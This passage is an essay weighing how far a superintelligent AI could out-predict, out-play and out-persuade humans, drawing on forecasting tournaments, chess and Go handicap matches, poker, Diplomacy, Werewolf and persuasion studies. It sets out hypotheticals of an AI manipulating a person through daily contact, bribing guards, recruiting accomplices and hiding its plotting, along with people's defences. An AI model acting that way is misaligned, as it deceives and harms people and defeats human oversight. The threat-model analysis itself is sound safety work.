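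Suppose a tournament asks which government ministers will resign this year. Given everything the public knows, half have a 10 percent chance of resigning and half have a 30 percent chance. A perfect forecaster can tell which ministers are in which half. For a minister with a 10 percent chance, she scores 0.81 if the minister resigns and 0.01 if not, which averages 0.09. For a minister with a 30 percent chance, she averages 0.21.

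| Forecaster | 10% ministers | 30% ministers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 20% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Knows each minister's chance | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Nobody with the same information can expect an error below 0.15. The forecaster who gives every minister a 20 percent chance of resigning has an expected error only 0.01 higher, although he can't tell which ministers are in trouble. He is also perfectly calibrated, because a fifth of the ministers do resign, so good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is near the ceiling. In a tournament with 25 ministers of each kind, he would beat the perfect forecaster by luck about 18 percent of the time.

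Suppose a reporter finds out which ministers have quarrelled with the prime minister. Of the ministers who seemed to have a 30 percent chance, a third have quarrelled and have an 80 percent chance, while the rest have a 5 percent chance. The reporter's average error is 0.085 on this group and 0.0875 overall, far better than the perfect forecaster's, without the reporter being any cleverer. The perfect forecaster's error of 0.15 was irreducible only without knowledge of the quarrels.

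An AI can gain some of the reporter's advantage by reading public information that people don't have time to read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Humans can still learn things nobody has written down, for example by talking to a minister over lunch.

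How predictable events are also depends on the subject. Astral Codex Ten compares forecasters with someone who always says 50 percent. Prediction markets on sport beat that baseline by about 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat it by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. The sports result would therefore be much too low as a general limit on prediction.

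### Chaos, and steering what nobody can predict

AI Impacts argues that chaos makes some things unpredictable for any intelligence, which supports a low ceiling without relying on scores. Detailed weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. No instrument is perfect, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can magnify until it affects things large enough to see.

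Averages often stay predictable, such as Oslo's average temperature in January, but in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably or depend on the system's starting state. A superintelligence might find patterns in these systems that humans have missed, but it couldn't recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who wrote the piece, are much less certain about people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically or quite regularly. Nobody knows whether a whole brain magnifies atomic uncertainty enough to change what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. One reader replied that brains also do very improbable things reliably, such as getting people to the moon. Another said ordinary people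 manipulate each other all the time without predicting anyone's exact thoughts.

The most important reply is that an agent who can act doesn't need to predict everything, just as a driver in gusty wind doesn't need to predict every gust. A reader of AI Impacts went further and argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push can have a huge effect.

Suppose small differences in a system's state double every day, and an agent knows that state to within a millionth of its full range and can push it by a thousandth of the range. After ten days the effect of the push has grown about a thousandfold, so the agent could have sent the system almost anywhere. The agent's measurement error has grown by the same factor but is still only about a thousandth of the range, so the agent could have aimed quite accurately. After another ten days the error covers the whole range, and the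 agent no longer knows where the system is unless it has measured and pushed again.

So steering someone requires continued contact, as another reader pointed out. If a persuader's influence fades unless the persuader keeps correcting it, then "a nature retreat is enough to clear their mind". This fading offers little protection against an assistant the person consults every morning, or when the first conversation leads to an irreversible act such as a bank transfer.

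People close to the target can influence them too. If a sister notices that her brother has become oddly keen on a new investment, she can talk to him every evening, and she doesn't need to be as clever as the AI to undo a small change in his views. People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls dice each night to choose his route, no amount of intelligence will let an AI predict tomorrow's route, though a burglar could still bribe him.

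### How predictable are people's lives?

In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave research teams data on about 4,200 American families, with almost 13,000 variables describing each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six things about the families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some families' answers to test the predictions, and 160 teams submitted valid ones.

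Each model was scored by the share of the variation in an outcome that it explained. A model that predicts the average for everyone scores about 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best models scored only about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables did almost as well as the best ones. The teams also tended to make large errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

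That could mean life is mostly unpredictable this far ahead, or that the data left out what mattered. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for a follow-up published in 2024. They attributed some of the error to events after the data ended, some to things the surveys hadn't measured, and some to having too few families to learn from. A superintelligence with the same surveys couldn't reduce the first two kinds of error, but it might reduce the third by using other knowledge about how families work.

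Studying more families might not have made much difference. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how widely people would share posts on Twitter. They had extensive data about the posts, the users and those users' past success, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in sharing. They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. With complete knowledge of the posts in advance, predictions could be very accurate, but even slight uncertainty about a post's quality made them much worse.

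The role of chance would be easier to measure if the same events could be run several times, and Salganik had already done this with pop music. In an experiment published in 2006, he, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided many of the listeners into eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest depended a lot on luck. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. Even an excellent judge of music could not have predicted both results from the song alone.

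Salganik and Watts later tested whether they could influence this unpredictable market. They inverted the rankings so that the least popular songs looked the most popular. Most songs moved towards their false rank, because listeners copied what they thought others were choosing. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. This is good evidence that someone can influence outcomes they couldn't have predicted. It also suggests that this influence is limited, since listeners could hear for themselves that some of the supposed hits weren't very good.

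A manipulator usually cares more about one person than about a whole market. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well AI could imitate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to predict that person's survey answers. The participants answered the survey themselves, then answered it again two weeks later.

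When asked the same questions again, the participants repeated their original answers about 81 percent of the time. The simulations matched those original answers about 69 percent of the time, so Park and colleagues reported that they were 85 percent as accurate as the participants at reproducing them. Simulations given only basic facts, such as a person's age and politics, scored 71 percent on the same measure, 14 points lower than the simulations based on interviews.

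The 85 percent figure may make the simulations look closer to the ceiling than they are. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and people give their usual answer 90 percent of the time. If a person answers the survey twice, the two sets of answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). But a perfect predictor would always name the usual answer and be right 90 percent of the time. People's consistency with themselves can therefore be lower than the true ceiling. The real survey also had questions with more than two answers, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gap to close could be about 20 points instead of 12.

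Opinions on a standard survey are also fairly easy to guess. When Park's simulations played economic games, such as choosing how much money to share with a stranger, they were only about 66 percent as consistent with the participants as the participants were with themselves. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's earlier answers to hundreds of questions, and compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. Guessing what most people think gets many survey answers right, but it doesn't help much in predicting how one person differs from everybody else.

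These twins came from surveys and ordinary language models. A system that had read someone's messages for five years would know much more about that person, so the results are better evidence about what AI can do now than about any ceiling on prediction.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Metaculus has run the most careful series of contests between AI and top human forecasters on world events. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answered the same 99 questions as a group of AI systems, or "bots". Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck against the professionals couldn't affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

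A team's head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the team gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the other team gave it. If the bots give an event a 40 percent chance, the professionals give it 50 percent, and it happens, the bots score about −22. The table shows the bot team's average score in each season.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
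|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. At −1.25 the difference is about 1 percent, which is too small to show that the professionals were really better. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is probably too large to be luck, but the bots hadn't improved steadily before then, so it's hard to say how fast they are improving.

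The humans did better on other measures from the same season. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and the professional team did better on 64 percent of the questions. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals'. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half. It isn't obvious who benefits from that difference, since an AI can read a lot in that time.

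The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone, in which people and bots answer about fifty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on the site put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 percent. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won on 5 September, the first ever to win the Cup, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In October, The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AIs had taken the top two places.

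Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, as the man who says 20 percent for every minister shows. During the summer, AIs held five of the top ten places. If those ten leaders had been equally skilled, AIs would have taken both of the top two places about 22 percent of the time (5/10 × 4/9), so the result fits equal skill at least as well as it fits a large AI lead. The Cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for a long time, which favors AIs because they can keep updating their forecasts without tiring. Hindustan Times notes that the humans who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world, and Telling the Future calls such tournaments "exhibition results".

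ForecastBench compares AIs with superforecasters on a much larger number of questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute thinks these are a better test of human-like judgment than its other questions, which come from sources such as economic data and favour anyone who can look up a lot of numbers. Statistical tests found no clear difference between the leading systems and the superforecasters, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good.

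The human forecasts also date from 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but it admits that the comparison gets less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AIs are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a reason to object, but the objection is fair.

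In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum contributor Dominus (2026) describes a different problem. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is already a good forecast. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices and found that 442 were clearly worse and none was clearly better, after correcting for the number of comparisons. One of Cassi's entries and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

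Copying the price would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50. ForecastBench's own basic AI systems typically scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it. So a high score on these questions mostly reflects the price, and both the superforecasters and Cassi's system scored only about five points higher than copying it would have.

About half of the questions had market prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, and nobody can improve much on a price of 97 percent for something that is almost certain. This weakens an argument someone could make for a low ceiling, that markets have already found nearly everything there is to know. Dominus also found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50 percent.

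Betting profits seem to be stronger evidence, because bettors have to disagree with the price to make money. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Some of that profit probably came from searching more markets, since an AI can check hundreds every week, while a human might need hours to find one mispriced bet. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat this on the same scale, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

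### Scores that would separate the two views

AIs could match the best humans whether human skill is near the ceiling or far below it. In the second case, AIs would still have to pass through human level on the way up, and they may be doing so now.

Alexander used three analogies to guess roughly how far the best possible AI could exceed the best humans at forecasting. From smallest to largest, they were the gain from simple statistical models to prediction markets, the gain from ordinary professional forecasters to the Samotsvety team of star forecasters, and the gain from human champions to chess programs. He estimated that, for events that a prediction market puts at 50 percent and that then happen, the AI would have given an average probability of 54 to 62 percent.

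A score of 54 percent requires real knowledge, even though it looks small. Suppose an AI takes many events that the market puts at 50 percent and correctly sorts them into two equal groups, one with a 64 percent chance of happening and one with a 36 percent chance. Events in the first group happen more often, so the AI's average forecast for the events that do happen is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54 percent. To average 62 percent, it would have to sort them into groups with chances of about 75 and 25 percent, and either level of accuracy would be very valuable to an insurer or a general.

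If the humans always said 50 percent, the first AI would lead them by about 4 points a question on Metaculus's scale, and the second by about 13. The leads would be smaller on questions where the humans were already fairly sure. A 13-point lead would be obvious after one season. A 2-point lead would take about 330 questions, or more than three seasons, to clearly exceed the margin of error if there were as much random variation as in spring 2026.

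If the bots' lead over fresh teams of professionals grows to 5 points and then 10, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting. If the lead stays within a point or two of zero for several seasons while new models keep getting much better at mathematics and programming, that will be strong evidence for their view.

A plateau could have other causes, though. The bots might all be reading the same news or following the same market prices. Bot makers told Metaculus that the quality of their bots' research was a bottleneck. To rule out these causes, organisers could hide the prices and give some systems ten times as much research time and better sources. If the extra research hardly changed the scores, and independently built systems still arrived at similar probabilities, the best explanation would be that there was little left to find.

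Forecasting errors that are repeatedly in the same direction are a sign of room for improvement, because a better forecaster could correct for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts think this was one mistake that affected many related questions, and that forecasters needn't repeat it.

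Tournament questions also leave out a kind of prediction that a schemer would need, which is how a particular action, such as sending an email, would change what happens. About a year before Alexander's piece, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

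Researchers can't rerun real events to see what a different email would have done. The institute is therefore testing how well AIs predict the effects of decisions in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. An AI that did well at this might still be bad at predicting people. But if it did badly even in the game, there would be less reason to expect it to foresee the effects of its own plots.

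## How far above humans strategic play can go

Games are the easiest way to compare machines with people, since both can play the same game and nobody disputes the result. Machines are now far better than any human at chess, but no machine can ever be much better than a careful person at rock-paper-scissors. It is harder to say how far machines could surpass people in games that involve talking.

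### Five levels, on paper

Chess players use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, from d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

We can call a player one level above another if she can expect to score 75 percent against him. This takes a gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 Elo points. She then scores three points for each of his, and each further level triples that ratio. Two levels give her 90 percent, three give her 96 percent and four give her almost 99 percent. A gap of 800 Elo points is about four levels, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games.

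Magnus Carlsen led the official human ratings in May 2026 with 2840, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). In the same month CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. The difference is 952 points, or five levels.

But the two numbers come from separate pools of players. CCRL's programs don't play humans for their ratings, so the group could add 500 points to every program's rating without changing the predicted results of games between them. Ratings also differ between CCRL's own lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, a difference of more than a level, even though both lists are for versions of chess with shuffled starting positions.

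A safer estimate uses only one pool. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2. CCRL rated the best program of that year at 2921 and the best program of 2021 at 3506, according to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*. That is a gain of three levels, starting from a program that was probably at least as good as the champion. The gains weren't shrinking either, since the best rating rose by 248 points in the first seven years and by 337 in the next eight. However, programs may improve less against people than they do against other programs.

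### Chess without a rook

Games with a handicap avoid the problem of separate rating pools, because humans and machines play each other directly. They also measure how far skill can make up for fewer resources. Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on a neural network, has versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human | Score (Leela first) |
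|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 club players and masters | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| A queen (the human gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

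Caruana and Nakamura are among the best players in the world. Benjamin is a former US champion whose rating had fallen to 2473. Kaufman reported the two knight matches in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), and the Nakamura match in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The slow rook games are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge open to strong players, in which only Xiong came out ahead.

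Without its rook, Leela wins by complicating the game until the human overlooks something. In Jerusalem, no human won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another chess program, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The humans who won mostly found ways to simplify the position.

Being brilliant at ordinary chess wasn't enough for the chess engine Leela to beat a grandmaster from a handicap. In March 2024, a version using a normal network started without a knight and lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara. That December, a version trained specially for handicap games beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, by 9.5–4.5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). An AI that is very good at dealing with equals might likewise need separate practice at exploiting people's mistakes.

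Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in three-minute games against top grandmasters, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The slower pace therefore helped the humans by almost 600 rating points, or about three levels. Increasing the handicap from a knight to a rook helps them by only about one level. Kaufman estimates that a slow game would be fair for a human rated about 2600 if Leela gave up a knight, and about 2400 if it gave up a rook.

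On these estimates, Carlsen would be a clear favourite in a slow match if Leela gave up a knight, which Kaufman counts as about three pawns. This fits the earlier figure of 2.4 pawns and supports the sceptics' comparison with a program that starts without half its pieces. However, Leela was playing at blitz speed on home computers and might do better on a faster machine.

A finance director who has to approve a payment before a phone call ends is under time pressure similar to that in blitz chess, and she is in a much better position if she can wait until the next day.

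### Two stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and the player with more points wins. The weaker player can get a head start by placing extra stones first. A two-stone head start is worth about 18 points.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. In Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he explained that he had asked for two stones because humans can't beat AI in an even game and three would have given him the advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. Shin said he couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two.

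Three games are too few to settle much. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that FineArt, another program, wins about 90 percent of its casual games against professionals who take two stones. If Shin had a 10 percent chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent of the time if he had a 30 percent chance. Morse also says the organisers turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games, and that the sponsors plan to make it stronger next year.

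Knowledge of the opponent also mattered. Shin said KataGo's unusual second move in the opening game made a month of preparation useless, although he thought the move itself lost about a point. In the second game, KataGo began a long, intricate sequence in which many players make mistakes. Shin had memorised it and played more than 50 moves without an error, and by the end of the sequence a quarter of the board was settled, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. KataGo is given no information that its opponent is a person who may have studied the moves it usually plays. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of practice with AI, humans would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap.

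Morse believes KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because the best programs can barely beat each other. If two stones make a fair game between Shin and KataGo, Shin is within about 32 points of perfect play, or roughly three stones. Long before programs were any good, Go players used to say that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap against God, and they may have been about right.

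But programs that barely beat each other may share a weakness. Tony Wang and other researchers trained a program to find mistakes in KataGo, and it discovered a tactic, encircling groups of stones, that ordinary human players could copy. KataGo's developers have since trained it on those positions, but Morse expects that other such positions exist. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the program in positions that a computer can solve completely, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of its games against the solver.

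A program can be almost certain to win an even game and yet lose its advantage if its opponent starts with two extra stones, because small gains add up over a long game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better player gains an average of 0.15 points on each of 100 turns, while chance moves the score by about a point each turn. She finishes 15 points ahead on average, give or take 10, and wins 93 percent of the time, which puts her more than two levels above her opponent. But if he started 18 points ahead, he would win about 62 percent of the games.

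An AI could be several levels above people at some kind of planning and still lose to an opponent with somewhat more money, information or legal power. How large an advantage the opponent would need depends on the contest, and nobody has measured it for anything like a struggle between an AI and a government.

### Rock, paper and two-thirds of the average

If you choose rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, you will on average win, lose and draw equally often against anyone. A superintelligence could beat you only by seeing your choice in advance. Against someone who plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, it could play paper every time and, on average, win ten more rounds than it lost in every hundred. As in the chimpanzees' button game, this advantage comes entirely from the opponent's habits.

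*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to introduce the strange moves Leela plays when it is far behind. A bad move can be a good choice if the opponent is unlikely to find the right reply.

Too much logic can even be a handicap. In another game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to guess at random, averaging 50, will choose 33. Someone who expects everybody to think of that will choose 22, and the next steps are about 15 and 10. Continuing this reasoning endlessly leads to 0, the only number equal to two-thirds of itself.

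But guessing 0 loses if other people stop reasoning sooner. When a Danish newspaper ran the game in 2005, more than 19,000 people entered, and the winning number was 21.6, so the average guess was about 32. To win, a player needed to think only one step further than the typical entrant.

A superintelligence would do well at this game by understanding people, but its advantage would be limited. Even if it predicted the average perfectly, it would only tie with anyone who happened to pick the same number. In a 2025 experiment, Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested picked lower numbers than humans do, which is a mistake if the other players are ordinary people.

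With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they choose 0 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, which is closer to 0. A player who chooses 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the other player is thinking. So whether understanding people helps at all can depend on a small change in the rules.

### How luck hides skill in poker

A program can bluff well at poker without reading people, by betting on weak hands just often enough that opponents can't profit from calling or folding more. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved a two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program played so close to perfectly that a human playing for a lifetime couldn't be confident of having beaten it.

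Perfect play of this kind protects a player from losing on average, but it may not win the most money. As Lantz points out, someone who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist is playing badly, because he could win far more by exploiting the tourist's mistakes. But to do that he has to leave the safe strategy, and a tourist who was only pretending to be drunk could then take advantage of him.

Luck in poker makes real differences in skill hard to see. Suppose the better player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), and chance typically moves her result over those hands by about 100 big blinds.

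| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 94% |

If we treat a whole poker session as one game, the better player is less than a tenth of a level above her opponent over 100 hands and about two and a half levels above him over 100,000, even though her skill stays the same. An AI with a small advantage in each conversation could likewise seem ordinary to everyone who talked to it and still come out well ahead over a million conversations, provided its gains and losses add up as poker winnings do.

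This is why serious tests against humans used so many hands. The poker program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015, but its makers called the result a statistical tie. Its successor, Libratus, won clearly over 120,000 hands in 2017.

Tests between language models have been smaller. In October 2025, nine of them played about 3,800 hands in a contest called PokerBattle. OpenAI's o3 finished first, winning about $36,700, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished second, winning about $33,600. The big blind was $20, so the gap between them was about 150 big blinds. With the amount of luck assumed in the table, chance alone would typically move one player's total by about 600 big blinds. Neither model played a human, and the gap is too small to tell which of the two was better.

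### Winning by talking

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to the social skill that worries people. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. The game has no dice, and players can break their promises.

The best-known test against humans is still the one Meta published in 2022 for its program Cicero. Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy with 82 people, under rules that allowed only a few minutes of negotiation each turn. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 percent, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that Cicero was better than the best humans, because its opponents were a mixed online field.

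It also doesn't show that Cicero was good at persuasion. The program combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves, and its success may have come mostly from the planning. Another Meta program had already beaten a field of 62 people in a version of the game without talking. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and humans. Cicero usually outplayed the humans, but they were better at deceiving and persuading.

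Newer work mostly tests models against other models. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained to play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. One copy played against six copies of a rival program. The rival programs included a version of Cicero with part of its planning removed. DipLLM won 22.3 percent of its games, compared with about 14 percent for each of seven equal players. Its opponents eliminated it in 27.4 percent of games. These results show progress in planning moves but don't measure social skill.

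Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, without special training. Larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately. In a public series that Duffy ran the same year, o3 won by promising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a four-way draw and then betraying it. The rules didn't allow such a draw, and a wary human player might have checked them.

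Checking first whether a model can play at all also makes its diplomacy easier to judge. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models against passive neutral powers with negotiation switched off, then put them in games with two to five active players. Without the first test, a model that lost because it misread the map could look like a poor negotiator.

Werewolf depends much more on talk. A few players are secretly werewolves who kill one villager each night, and each day the whole group argues about whom to vote out. In August 2025 the company Foaster published the results of a 210-game contest between seven language models. One model played the werewolves and another the villagers, and then they swapped. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, which puts it about three levels above the average of the other six.

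That is a large gap in a game of lying and detecting lies, so models can differ a great deal in this kind of skill. But no humans took part, so nobody can tell from these games how far above or below a good human player GPT-5 was. The other models may just have been easy to fool. Stronger models have appeared since, and the obvious next experiment is to seat them anonymously among experienced human players for a few hundred games.

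Bargaining has a clearer ceiling in simple cases. If a seller won't accept less than $80 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than $100, they have only $20 to argue over. A buyer who would normally pay $90 can save at most another $10, even with a superintelligence advising her. A skilled negotiator can gain more when the two sides can trade several things, such as price, delivery date and a warranty, or when one side can change what the other believes the bicycle is worth.

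In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT reported on more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents using instructions written by competition entrants. Warm agents tended to do better, much as research on human negotiation would suggest. This is weak evidence against the idea that machines would quickly find tactics unlike those humans use, because people wrote the instructions and the agents were imitating human conversation.

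### What games leave out

One AI did worse running a real shop than AIs did in these contests. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office. The staff talked it into giving them discounts and interested it in selling metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. The customers had no agreed rules to follow, so they tried whatever amused them, and the model had to deal with tricks that nobody had listed in advance. It was an early model, and later ones may be harder to fool.

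The rules of chess prevent that kind of surprise. They also keep outside accidents from disrupting a program's plans, so Barak and Edelman's argument that long plans gain least from extra thinking hardly applies to chess.

Practice is also much easier in games, because the rules determine who won. An AI that practised recruiting accomplices on real people would risk being reported, and even a success could be hard to recognise. If a guard agrees to help, the AI may not know for months whether he meant it or reported the approach to his employer.

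Shin agreed to play KataGo for up to five hours a game. He couldn't ask a colleague for advice during a game, add a third handicap stone when he got into trouble, or unplug the computer. People who suspect that an AI is plotting against them can do these things or their equivalents. The AI could also change the situation, for instance by paying the colleague, and unlike KataGo, it might hide that it was competing with anyone.

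## How far conversation can change people's minds

Persuasion has been tested better than Werewolf has, because researchers have set AI and skilled humans the same task with thousands of ordinary people. The most thorough test is a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included 18,978 conversations across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

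### Debaters, canvassers and a £1,000 prize

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, had an online text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Each participant talked with an AI trying to persuade them, a human trying to persuade them, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. The third group was the control, and comparing the others with it removes the drift that can occur when people answer the same question twice. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

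The table gives each human group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it, both in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

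The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and they earned £140 an hour. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI.

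Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by about one point, which is small enough to be chance. Eight hours may be too short, since Go players have learned a lot from programs over ten years.

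Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, because they assessed coached debaters both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments. This result is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because each person held only about 13 conversations, so the method pulls every estimate towards the average for that person's group and makes very high scores rare. But even without this adjustment, only three estimates were clearly above AI's average, while luck alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

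As in poker, whether this puts AI "levels above" the debaters depends on how many conversations count as one game. Suppose the change in people's ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented figure, whoever is talking to them. If an AI and a debater each talked to one person, the AI would produce the bigger change about 56 percent of the time, a lead of only a quarter of a level on the scale used for chess. If they each talked to a hundred people, the AI would have the higher average about 95 percent of the time, a lead of more than two and a half levels.

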